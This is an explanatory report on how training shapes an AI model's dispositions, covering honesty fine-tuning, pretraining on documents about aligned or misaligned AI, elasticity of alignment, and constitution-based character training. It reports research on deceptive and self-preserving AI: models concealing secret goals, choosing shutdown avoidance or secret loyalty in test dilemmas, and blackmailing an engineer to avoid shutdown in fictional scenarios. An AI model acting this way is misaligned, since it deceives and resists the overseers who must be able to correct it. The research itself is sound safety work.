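# Sculptable AI systems: how training shapes a model's dispositions and what limits it

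## What it means for an AI system to be sculptable

An AI system is sculptable to the extent that its developers can choose its dispositions through training. A disposition is a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, such as candour, caution or deference to instructions. The language models behind assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini acquire their dispositions in training, and developers can control which ones they acquire only indirectly.

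A developer who wants an assistant to admit its mistakes can change the text the model trains on, since there is no setting for candour she could turn up. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt of this kind with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on artificial documents describing Gemini as having certain traits, then on artificial chats in which it displayed them. They found the chats effective at instilling the traits, even in situations unlike the training data.

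She can also write example answers. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) started from 385 school-level factual questions and built two short conversations from each, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. The researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it learned to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

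A developer can also change what earns a reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that, on request, follows its answer with a "confession" that lists what the instructions required and whether the answer complied. A separate scorer rates the confession only for honesty, and that rating does not affect the reward for the answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

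None of this training acts on the disposition directly. OpenAI's scorer can reward only what it rates as honest, and the discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* on the forum LessWrong points out that when a model reports that nothing is wrong, checking the report is as hard as checking the original answer. Training may also change less than the developer hoped. OpenAI notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and in Li, Phuong and Tan's experiment, GPT-4.1 carried out secret instructions as often after training as before, though it now admitted to having them.

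### A working definition

"Sculptable" has no settled technical meaning. Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) uses "sculpting" for the way a learning algorithm would keep fitting the desires of a hypothetical brain-like AI to its reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, describes something closer to present practice in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, comparing the product of the first training stage to a block of marble and later training to the carving.

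In this report, sculptability means how far developers can choose a system's dispositions through training. The nearest established word for these dispositions is "character", which *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) defines as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes, among other things, how a system handles ethically significant situations. This report also includes more mundane dispositions, such as long-windedness. It uses four measures of sculptability, which are a working scheme rather than a standard from the literature.

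- Reach is the range of dispositions that training can produce at all.
- Precision is the degree to which developers can produce one disposition without side effects on the rest of the system's behaviour.
- Generalisation is whether the disposition holds in unfamiliar situations. An assistant that admits errors in geography questions may or may not admit that it deleted a file.
- Durability is whether the disposition survives further training.

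A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. Doing better on a measure is not always desirable, because a developer who has instilled the wrong disposition will want it to be easy to change. Reach has the least direct evidence so far. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that some characters may be very hard to train, because the text a model first learns from may steer it towards a small number of character types, but they present this as a possible constraint, not a finding.

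### Weights, updates and the stages of training

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the procedure again. The same weights encode both French grammar and a habit of apologising, and nobody writes either in by hand.

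Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model did on an example. In text prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.20 gives a loss of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.21 gives about 1.56. Calculus yields, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, and a gradient update moves all the weights a small step against it:

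$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ denotes the weights, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. One update changes very little, but training repeats it a great many times.

Developers usually apply such updates in stages. Pretraining, the first and largest, uses a vast body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any document. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of update to a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations in which an assistant gives good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples, a scorer rates them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, including character training, which aims at a chosen set of traits and values. Developers often interleave the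 stages or add one called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning.

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) criticizes the usual order of training because a model acquires most of its skills before anyone attends to its values, and likens the later correction to "putting lipstick on a pig". Whether the later stages are that superficial is an empirical question, and the answer matters for both reach and durability.

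The update rule makes precise training difficult because the loss measures only whether the right tokens became more probable, not which feature of the example the developer cared about. Goodfire gives the example of a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. When the company broke down the effect of this kind of text on the model's internal features, it found that the text also pushed the model towards encouraging language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". Goodfire says that deleting the pirate component from the update fails because training produces the same result in another way, but that other algorithms can separate the maths from the pirate talk.

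Training the assistant to admit mistakes also had side effects. Li, Phuong and Tan tested their model on cases where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before a conversation. GPT-4.1 followed the system prompt in 72% of these cases before fine-tuning and 61% after. The researchers traced the drop to the deliberate wrong answers in the training data. The model also learned to answer as briefly as its training examples did, which lowered its scores on hard questions until the researchers prompted it to reason step by step.

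Training an assistant to reconsider its answers may have the side effect of making it give up right answers as readily as wrong ones. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small open models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often they abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones. Lee then tried steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity as it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. In one model, Qwen3-4B, steering cut the share of right answers abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. In that test, the model had to answer immediately, without reasoning. When it could write up to 1,024 tokens before answering, and was not steered, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers and abandoned about 14% of its right ones, and Lee no longer found a shared internal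 signal behind the two behaviors. Some of the apparent trade-off may therefore come from the test conditions.

### Prompts and stored memories

Lee also tried the easiest remedy, a system prompt telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. It had no measurable effect, at least with short replies. Other prompts change behaviour a great deal, but a prompt acts only through the input. It leaves the weights unchanged, and its effect ends when someone removes the text.

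Stored memory lies in between. Many assistants save notes about past conversations and insert the relevant ones into later inputs. The weights again stay the same, but the system may behave differently for months because of something a user told it once. A useful test, proposed by Zare (2026) in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, is whether a retrieved memory only supplies more text or lastingly changes how the system evaluates things and acts. Zare doubts that an external log or a persona description amounts to character in today's systems. MacAskill and Davidson define an AI's character more broadly, including the system prompt and any output filters, because users interact with the whole system.

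An account of sculptability needs to treat changes to a model's weights separately from changes to its prompt or memory. Training changes the weights, and undoing it takes more training or a return to an older copy, whereas anyone with access can edit a prompt or a memory in a minute. Both kinds of change affect how the released system acts, so a developer who tests only the weights has not tested everything that shapes its behavior.

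### Behaviour and disposition

During training, a developer can see what a model does but not why, and the same behaviour can have many causes. The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up preferring red barns, but it might equally end up preferring smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from the owner, bright colours, or some mixture of these. All of these preferences get the barn painted. They lead to different behaviour only when circumstances change, such as when the owner is away or a tin of bright yellow paint stands next to the red.

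An assistant that admits mistakes during training may have learned any of several dispositions. It might report errors whenever it has made them, say "No, my previous response was false" whenever a user sounds doubtful, or produce whatever a scorer tends to accept as a confession. If doubtful users in the training set are always right and the scorer is always accurate, these three dispositions are indistinguishable, and a perfect training score is equal evidence for each.

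In their LessWrong post on *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe two models that received identical fine-tuning on chats expressing preferences for certain cheeses. Before that, one model had trained on documents that explained those preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. After fine-tuning, each model generalised according to the explanation in its own documents, since the chats were consistent with both.

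That result is more encouraging than the barn story, in which the developer has no control over which motive wins, but it comes from a toy case. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early negative results from a related method, in which a model is trained on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. Documents about misaligned AI lowered the model's alignment in tests on closely related subjects, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in step-by-step reasoning. Neither kind of document made a substantial difference in more realistic tests.

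A disposition can extend further or less far than expected. Li, Phuong and Tan gave their fine-tuned model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, with a secret goal in the system prompt and orders to conceal it, and then questioned it. They scored the replies with F1, which combines the share of secret goals the questioning caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.98, although its fine-tuning had involved only factual questions.

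Yet when the researchers trained only on the admissions, and supplied the wrong answers as background instead of training the model to produce them, the model no longer revealed any details of the secret goals under questioning. In another variant, they used hard questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer. Training on factually correct admissions, which contradicted the model's own answer, produced little honesty elsewhere. It became considerably more honest when the admissions matched its answer, even though those admissions were false.

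Even the main result has two possible explanations. The model had to disobey the system prompt to confess, and the same fine-tuning had made it somewhat less obedient to system prompts in general. It may have confessed out of candour or because it had become less obedient. The researchers think candour was the main cause, but they recommend future tests in which confessing breaks no instruction. More generally, tests can distinguish between possible dispositions by using situations where each would lead to different behaviour.

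Zare finds the same distinction in Aristotle, who separates the virtuous person from the self-controlled one. Both do the right thing, but the self-controlled person has to resist an inclination to do otherwise. A disposition can also exist without ever showing in behavior, as in Byrnes's example of someone who wants to visit Paris but has never gone.

The problem becomes practical for developers when a system moves into a new kind of work. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) recall in *Teaching Claude Why* that, in fictional scenarios, models from several companies had taken actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper, the company's earlier alignment training had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but not for models that acted through tools. The models' good conduct in chat had therefore not shown which disposition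 lay behind it.

### Frozen and continually learning systems

Most assistants today run on weights that stay frozen after release. *How we teach AI models*, an introduction to training, explains that such models do not get smarter over time. A conversation may leave a note in a memory store, but the weights remain the ones the developer tested. Further training produces a new version, which the developer can test before anyone uses it.

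Even then, a trained disposition may not last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) finds that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a behaviour instilled by earlier fine-tuning, so a disposition can be lost without anyone intending to remove it. The behaviour survived better when the researchers began with a stage of midtraining or mixed in harmless examples written by the model itself.

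A continually learning system keeps changing after release, through updates to its weights or through memory that persists between tasks. Further training has no end date, and the data comes from users, tasks and the system's own earlier actions instead of being selected by the developer. A developer can test reach, precision and generalisation on one fixed version of the system. Durability, however, depends on every later version, and none of them exist when she runs her tests. It also determines how long the other three results stay valid, since a finding about how candour generalises is of little use if the system is no longer candid.

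Small risks add up quickly in such a system. If each update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the assistant's readiness to admit mistakes, the chances are independent, and nothing restores that readiness, it has a 99.8% chance of surviving two updates but only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand. Real updates are not independent, and some may strengthen the disposition, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, a risk per update that a developer could accept in a model retrained twice a year would be far too high in one that updates every hour.

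## How pretraining limits what later training can change

During pretraining, before anyone trains it as an assistant, a language model learns to predict how an AI behaves. Its training text includes news about chatbots, science fiction, and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. To predict the next token in these documents, the model has to learn what the AIs in them tend to do. When a prompt then begins "You are an AI assistant" and describes a dilemma, a likely continuation is what an AI in those documents would do.

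Pretraining text about AI can shape a model's own behavior only if the model applies what it learned from one kind of text to a different kind. Researchers call this transfer out-of-context learning. For example, an article about a robot that resists shutdown describes another system in the third person, while the prompt addresses the model directly. If most writing about AI depicts it as treacherous, the result could be self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models behave badly partly because people have written so much about AIs that behave badly. This idea is related to the persona selection model, which a later section covers.

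In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for this starting point, the mix of good and bad behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt casts it in a given role. They tried to shift the prior by changing only the AI-related text in pretraining.

### Changing only the text about AI

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The baseline model trained on unfiltered text. For the filtered model, the researchers used a blocklist of terms such as "Skynet" and "OpenAI" to remove most documents about AI. The removed documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining data, and the researchers replaced them with other web text. Two more models trained on the unfiltered text plus artificial documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made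 up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

To measure the effect, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the current AI's values. The bad action always has a practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios for 2,671 questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and those for the other 1,503 came from a textbook. For each article question, language models wrote about 2,800 documents with a good choice and about as many with a bad one. They wrote none for the textbook questions, which therefore test whether the effect extends beyond the scenarios in the training data.

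All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and then direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of answers. This method makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. In the "late" variants, the artificial documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, and made up half of those tokens. The last column shows the results with a system prompt calling the model a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

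| Model | Before post-training, article questions | Before post-training, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After, with the "harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 39.6% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good documents throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good documents late | 0.9% | 0.6% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad documents throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
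| Bad documents late | 73.5% | 67.9% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

The good documents had a large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. After identical post-training, the model given good documents throughout still chose the bad action about 22 percentage points less often than the baseline. It got slightly worse during post-training, which Tice and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the safety examples used in post-training, which mostly concerned misuse such as requests for toxic content, and the questions, which concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself.

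The results for the bad documents are harder to explain by self-fulfilling misalignment. When these documents were spread throughout training, they raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on the article questions and made no difference on the textbook ones. After post-training, that model did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when the bad documents came late in training, the model remained worse than the baseline after post-training, and Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for these results.

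The gains came with some loss of capability. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model with good documents throughout scored 45% after post-training, against 49% for the baseline. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but the losses were uneven. The model still followed instructions as well as before, while its score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 66% to 55%. Giving the good documents late reduced the average loss to about two points. Some of the difference may be noise, because each model cost roughly $35,000 to train and the team could not afford to repeat runs with different random seeds.

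The study has other limitations. A choice between two written options measures what a model predicts an AI would do, and a model of this size cannot carry out the long tasks with tools in which misbehaviour would matter most. The study also copied its post-training recipe from OLMo-3's developers but left out the reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily. OLMo-3 7B, another open model of similar size, chose the bad action in 15.2% of the article questions without any of the added documents, while Llama-2 7B did so in 44.1%. The models also differ in their pretraining data, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it suggests there are other ways to reach a low rate.

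How far the effect generalises is also uncertain. The team also tried training on fiction, including public-domain classics such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a steadfast AI companion, but this worked much less well than the documents written around particular dilemmas. Tice and colleagues think the dilemma documents may owe much of their success to resembling the test questions. The textbook questions involve new scenarios but familiar themes. On a standard personality test, the good documents hardly changed broad traits such as agreeableness. This is reassuring if the aim is a precise change, but it suggests that the documents instil something narrower than a good character.

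### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Filtering stories about treacherous AIs out of the pretraining text lowered the rate from 45% to 31% before post-training, but afterwards the advantage over the baseline was only about four points. Adding good documents to the filtered text gave a post-training rate of 15.6%, no better than the 13.2% from adding them to unfiltered text.

The filtered model's lower rate may also reflect ignorance more than good dispositions, because the model had seen almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations. On personality questions addressed to "an artificial intelligence", its answers were closer to chance than the baseline's, and Tice and colleagues take this as a sign that it had little idea how an AI should behave. But ignorance cannot fully explain the lower rate, because guessing between two options would give a higher rate, 50%.

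The good documents, by contrast, often describe an AI that considers the bad action and rejects it, so they teach the model about temptations that filtering would remove from its training data. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful text in general. Among the models it compared, which had 1.7 billion weights, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary text generation straight after pretraining. The others had also trained on harmful material rewritten to explain why it was harmful.

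Blocklists are also imprecise. The one in Tice and colleagues' study removed a news report about a university discussion of military AI ethics, and there is little reason to keep such a text from a model that should behave ethically. Tice and colleagues still see a use for filtering out text that could help a model evade oversight, such as explanations of how developers monitor its reasoning.

### Elasticity

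The effects of pretraining may survive later training simply because there is so much more pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a theory of elasticity based on this idea. Elasticity is the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pretraining distribution with further training. Later work has extended and challenged the theory.

The theory treats a language model as a program for compressing text, which stores likely tokens in fewer bits than unlikely ones. If the model gives a token probability $p$, storing that token takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/16 takes four. The training loss measures the same quantity in different units. A model that predicts a dataset well therefore compresses it well, and Ji and colleagues use the compression rate, the encoded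 length divided by the original length, as a stand-in for the loss.

They then simplify. All text consists of zeros and ones, and a dataset becomes a tree in which every path is a possible response and the weight of each branch shows how common it is. A model of limited size can learn only the upper layers of the tree, and a larger model can learn more of them. When the model learns from several datasets $\mathcal{D}_i$ at once, the weights in the combined tree are averages in proportion to the sizes of the datasets:

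$$p^{\mathcal{D}} = \frac{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|\, p^{\mathcal{D}_i}}{\sum_i |\mathcal{D}_i|}$$

Suppose a polite refusal makes up 1% of the responses to some request in the pretraining data and 90% in the alignment data, and there is 99 times as much pretraining data as alignment data. Refusals then make up about 1.9% of the combined responses, which is nearly double the pretraining share but still far below 90%.

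The main theorem concerns three datasets: a large one for pretraining ($\mathcal{D}_1$), a much smaller one for alignment ($\mathcal{D}_2$), and a still smaller one for some later fine-tuning ($\mathcal{D}_3$). Let $k = |\mathcal{D}_1|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is very large, and $l = |\mathcal{D}_3|/|\mathcal{D}_2|$, which is very small. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the normalised compression rates for the first two datasets, then as the third grows

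$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor", so a little extra fine-tuning changes the model's fit to the alignment data roughly $k$ times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft spring much further than the stiff one. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring.

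The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The weights in each tree must follow the same heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with a few very common responses and many rare ones, and must be independent across datasets. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. The model must also fit all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. Ji and colleagues also read a rising normalised rate as worse compression, but they define it as a constant minus the compression rate, so it rises when compression improves. The theorem therefore supports the ratio between the two changes better than it supports the claim that both are losses, and that claim needs experimental evidence.

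### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two consequences. One, which they call resistance, is that moving a model away from its pretrained state should be harder than moving it back. They fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three snapshots of each along the way. They then trained earlier snapshots on answers from later ones, and later snapshots on answers from earlier ones. Training later snapshots on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons (three models, three datasets and three pairs of snapshots).

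Some gaps were large, such as 0.227 against 0.323 for Llama3-8B on a set of general instructions, and others were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721 for Llama2-7B on a set of questions about truthfulness. The backward direction could also have a lower loss without any pull from pretraining if the earlier snapshots wrote more predictable answers.

The other consequence is rebound, meaning that a model should return towards its pretrained state faster the further alignment has moved it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples scored higher at first, fell faster, and ended up lower. Their higher starting scores might explain the faster fall, but not the lower final scores. The decline slowed as training on bad examples continued,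 which Ji and colleagues interpret as resistance once the model is back near its pretrained state.

Rebound also grew with scale. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at first and then levelled off more. Snapshots of a small model, TinyLlama, showed the same trend as its pretraining grew from 2 to 3 trillion tokens. The theorem predicts the trend with pretraining data, since more data means a larger $k$. How elasticity depends on the number of weights is less clear, and Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative account to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the idea to single training examples and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's own predictions cause the most reversion.

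Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, challenge the idea that the pull is always towards pretraining. They divide the effect of each fine-tuning step into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current state. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -\pi^{+}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{+}_i)^2 + \pi^{-}\sum_i (\tilde{\pi}^{-}_i)^2$$

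Here $\pi^{+}$ is the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer and $\pi^{-}$ the probability that it does not. The sums measure how concentrated the model's choice of tokens is within each kind of answer, so the first sum is high for a model that always refuses in the same words. If both sums are 0.5, a model that answers acceptably 90% of the time has a rebound force of −0.4, which pushes it towards worse answers. A model that answers acceptably only 10% of the time has a force of +0.4, which pushes it towards better answers, so a badly behaved model should be unstable too.

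Huang and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. Models they had made safe quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe answers, and models they had made broadly misaligned recovered within a few steps of training on harmless ones. Ji and colleagues had already seen rebound in both directions with film reviews, which also fits their theory because a model that starts out neutral can return to neutral from either side.

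Another experiment distinguishes the two accounts better. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a disposition, trained them away from it until their scores matched those of the original model, then trained them towards it again. The models relearned the disposition faster when the first stage had been longer. A pull towards pretraining cannot explain this on its own, since the models had equal scores and differed only in their history. A developer who trains away a bad disposition may therefore leave it easy to revive, even if the model passes every test.

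The breadth of the training data also mattered. Huang and colleagues made four safety datasets, ranging from refusals in one fixed template to answers in many styles. Models trained on the narrower sets gained less safety, and they lost it faster in later training than equally safe models trained on broader sets. This happened even when the later data was ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. However, the researchers do not measure the two forces directly, and their theory covers only fine-tuning on limited amounts of data.

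### Does the larger dataset win?

If elasticity pulls a model more strongly towards the larger of its training datasets, desired behaviour learned in pretraining should be durable. Tice and colleagues' models allow a partial test of this prediction.

Some of their results support it. The model trained on good documents throughout, about 5.5 billion tokens, went from 9% to 13% during post-training. The late model was trained on a tenth as many and went from 1% to 15%. Another variant received the same small amount during midtraining only and went from 6% to 24%. The disposition changed less in the model trained on more of these documents. But the late model ended up within two points of that model, so most of the benefit did not depend on volume.

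The results for the bad documents are evidence against the prediction. The effect of the larger set disappeared after post-training, while a tenth as many documents added late in training had a lasting effect. The late documents also had the stronger effect in both directions before post-training. Dataset size alone cannot explain these results, and the order of training evidently matters too.

Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity directly, by training their post-trained models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. If the models were elastic, the baseline model should have drifted from 35% back towards 45%. Instead, all the models, including the baseline, stayed roughly where post-training had left them. An early draft had reported such a drift after a much shorter run, but the researchers withdrew the finding when it did not appear in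 the longer run.

This is evidence against a general tendency to revert to pretrained behaviour, but the test was mild. Post-training had already included multiple-choice questions and Python exercises from the same sources, so the extra data may have changed the models very little. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, training on unrelated instructions did make models less safe, especially after narrow safety training. Tice and colleagues used far larger and more varied post-training, which may be why its effects lasted. Loss of safety during training on new tasks is a practical problem for agents, which a later section covers.

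The good documents did not protect models against harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on good documents throughout. Instilling a disposition during pretraining may therefore help it survive ordinary post-training without making it hard to remove.

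Model size could affect these results, but the two ideas were tested over different size ranges. Ji and colleagues found stronger rebound in larger models and still saw elasticity in one with 72 billion weights. Tice and colleagues tested only models with 6.9 billion. If rebound keeps growing with size, good pretraining should matter more for frontier models. But those models also receive far more post-training, which reduces the imbalance that the theorem relies on. Tice and colleagues treat the effects of scale and heavier post-training as open questions.

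Differences between model families make it hard to apply results from one to another. With the "harmless" prompt, Llama-2 7B's rate of bad choices fell from 44% to 19%, while OLMo-3 7B's fell only from 15% to 13%. Base models also differ in the training they have already had. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B out of their safety experiments because its released base model had already had some safety training. Fine-tuning such a model acts on the effects of that training as well as those of raw web text.

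### When to intervene

Sam and colleagues asked when in pretraining to introduce the safety material. They trained models on 600 billion tokens and added the material from the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. The material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten with an explanation of the danger, examples of refusals, and a tag marking harmful passages.

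The best time to start depended on how the model would later generate text. With ordinary sampling, in which software picks each token at random from the ten most likely, the models that began after 20% or 60% were usually the safest. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at about 20% worked best. The researchers suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language and the world before safety training can affect it deeply, but they did not test this explanation.

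Starting from the beginning worked best with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations in parallel and drops those where the harmful-content tag is becoming likely. This makes sense because the method needs a model that has learned exactly which text deserves the tag. Models that started earlier also separated safe from harmful text more cleanly in their internal activity. But when attackers added specially optimised strings to their requests, SafeBeam held up better in the models that had started after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

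Models that started on safety data earlier also saw more of it in total, so the experiment does not fully isolate timing. But if quantity were decisive, the model that started immediately should have done best throughout, and it did not. More safety data in pretraining therefore does not guarantee that its effects will last.

### Raising a model instead of training it

*From Model Training to Model Raising* proposes a more radical use of pretraining, in which a model would learn values from the first token. Developers would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single narrator. The sentence "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" would precede the text of the novel, for example. The model would learn facts through lessons and conversations, such as one with a grandfather who explains forestry and the duty to look after a forest. Developers would also put simple material before hard ethical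 dilemmas, rather than ordering the text randomly as they do today.

The proposal rests on the idea that values will last if the model learns them together with its skills. If a model learned everything from a single first-person perspective, it would supposedly be hard for it to use its knowledge against its values, much as a person cannot easily set aside her upbringing. *Model Raising* presents this as an expectation and reports no experiments. It assumes that a first-person frame produces a stable character instead of a habit of beginning sentences with "I", and that values and skills become hard to separate inside the model when the same text teaches both.

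Existing language models would have to do the rewriting, because no one could rewrite trillions of words by hand. The proposal accepts that these teacher models have only shallow values, but its third assumption is that their students would acquire the same values more deeply by encountering them throughout training. Any flaws in those values could become deeper too. Developers would also have to choose the values before training began, and customers who want a flexible base model might not want one with firm commitments.

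The experiments on smaller changes to pretraining give the proposal mixed support. Tice and colleagues show that pretraining text can shift a model's choices and that the shift can survive post-training. But documents added at the very end had almost as much effect as documents present from the beginning, and stories about good AIs did worse than plain accounts of particular dilemmas. In Sam and colleagues' study, starting from the first token was often not the best choice. None of these experiments involved rewriting the whole corpus around one narrator, so they don't test the central claim, but they do give reason to doubt that earlier is always better.

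## Training a character with examples and written principles

Character training usually starts with a written description of the assistant a developer wants. Language models turn the description into thousands of example conversations, and the developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on them. Nobody has to write all the examples by hand, so the developer can change the intended character by editing a page of text and retraining.

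### From a sentence to a training example

Companies used the method before outsiders could study it. The first open implementation is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a description, or constitution, of about ten first-person sentences for each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a saboteur. The humorous persona's constitution includes the sentence "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously".

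The researchers next created situations in which each sentence matters, writing several user messages by hand and having a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extend them into a longer and more varied list. An invented example would be a user pointing out that the assistant has added up a restaurant bill wrongly.

A model then has to answer in character. In the original form of the method, it drafts an answer, criticises the draft using the constitution and revises it. The draft might be "I apologise for the confusion. The correct total is £46." The criticism would be that this admits the error without humour, and the revision might be "You're right, it's £46. Please don't let me near your tax return." The developer then fine-tunes the model on the revision.

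Maiya and colleagues use pairs of answers instead of revisions. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers each message with the constitution in its system prompt, and the model in training answers the same message without it. The two answers become a pair for direct preference optimisation, with the teacher's answer as the better one. If $y^+$ is the better answer to message $x$ and $y^-$ the worse one, the loss is

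$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a copy of it from before training, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how much the model has to change from $\pi_0$ to lower the loss. At the start $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is about 0.69. If training makes the better answer about 150 times more probable and the worse one 150 times less probable, the bracket is about 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

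As in Goodfire's pirate example, the model also learns features that the developer did not intend. The joke about the tax return is funnier than the apology, but it also agrees with the user more openly and leaves out the word "apologise". The developer needs many varied examples to separate the humour from these other differences.

The open implementation adds a stage that the researchers call introspection. The partly trained model answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a long encyclopaedia-style biography, a thousand times each. It also generates 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tune it on all 12,000 transcripts, hoping it will fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The results can be odd, as when a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

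### From constitutional AI to Claude's constitution

Anthropic introduced the cycle of drafting, criticising and revising in 2022, under the name constitutional AI, to make a model harmless without having people label large numbers of harmful answers. In a second stage, a model picked the better of two answers according to a written principle, and Anthropic used these choices to train a scorer for reinforcement learning, which the next section covers. Anthropic's researchers later found that even a single principle, "do what's best for humanity", could shape behaviour, and Maiya and colleagues based one of their personas on it.

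The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 was a list of principles, phrased as instructions for choosing between two answers. In 2024 the company described a variant of the method for training character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The constitution it published in January 2026 is closer to a long essay. It gives reasons for most of the values it describes and reserves absolute rules for a few extreme cases, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

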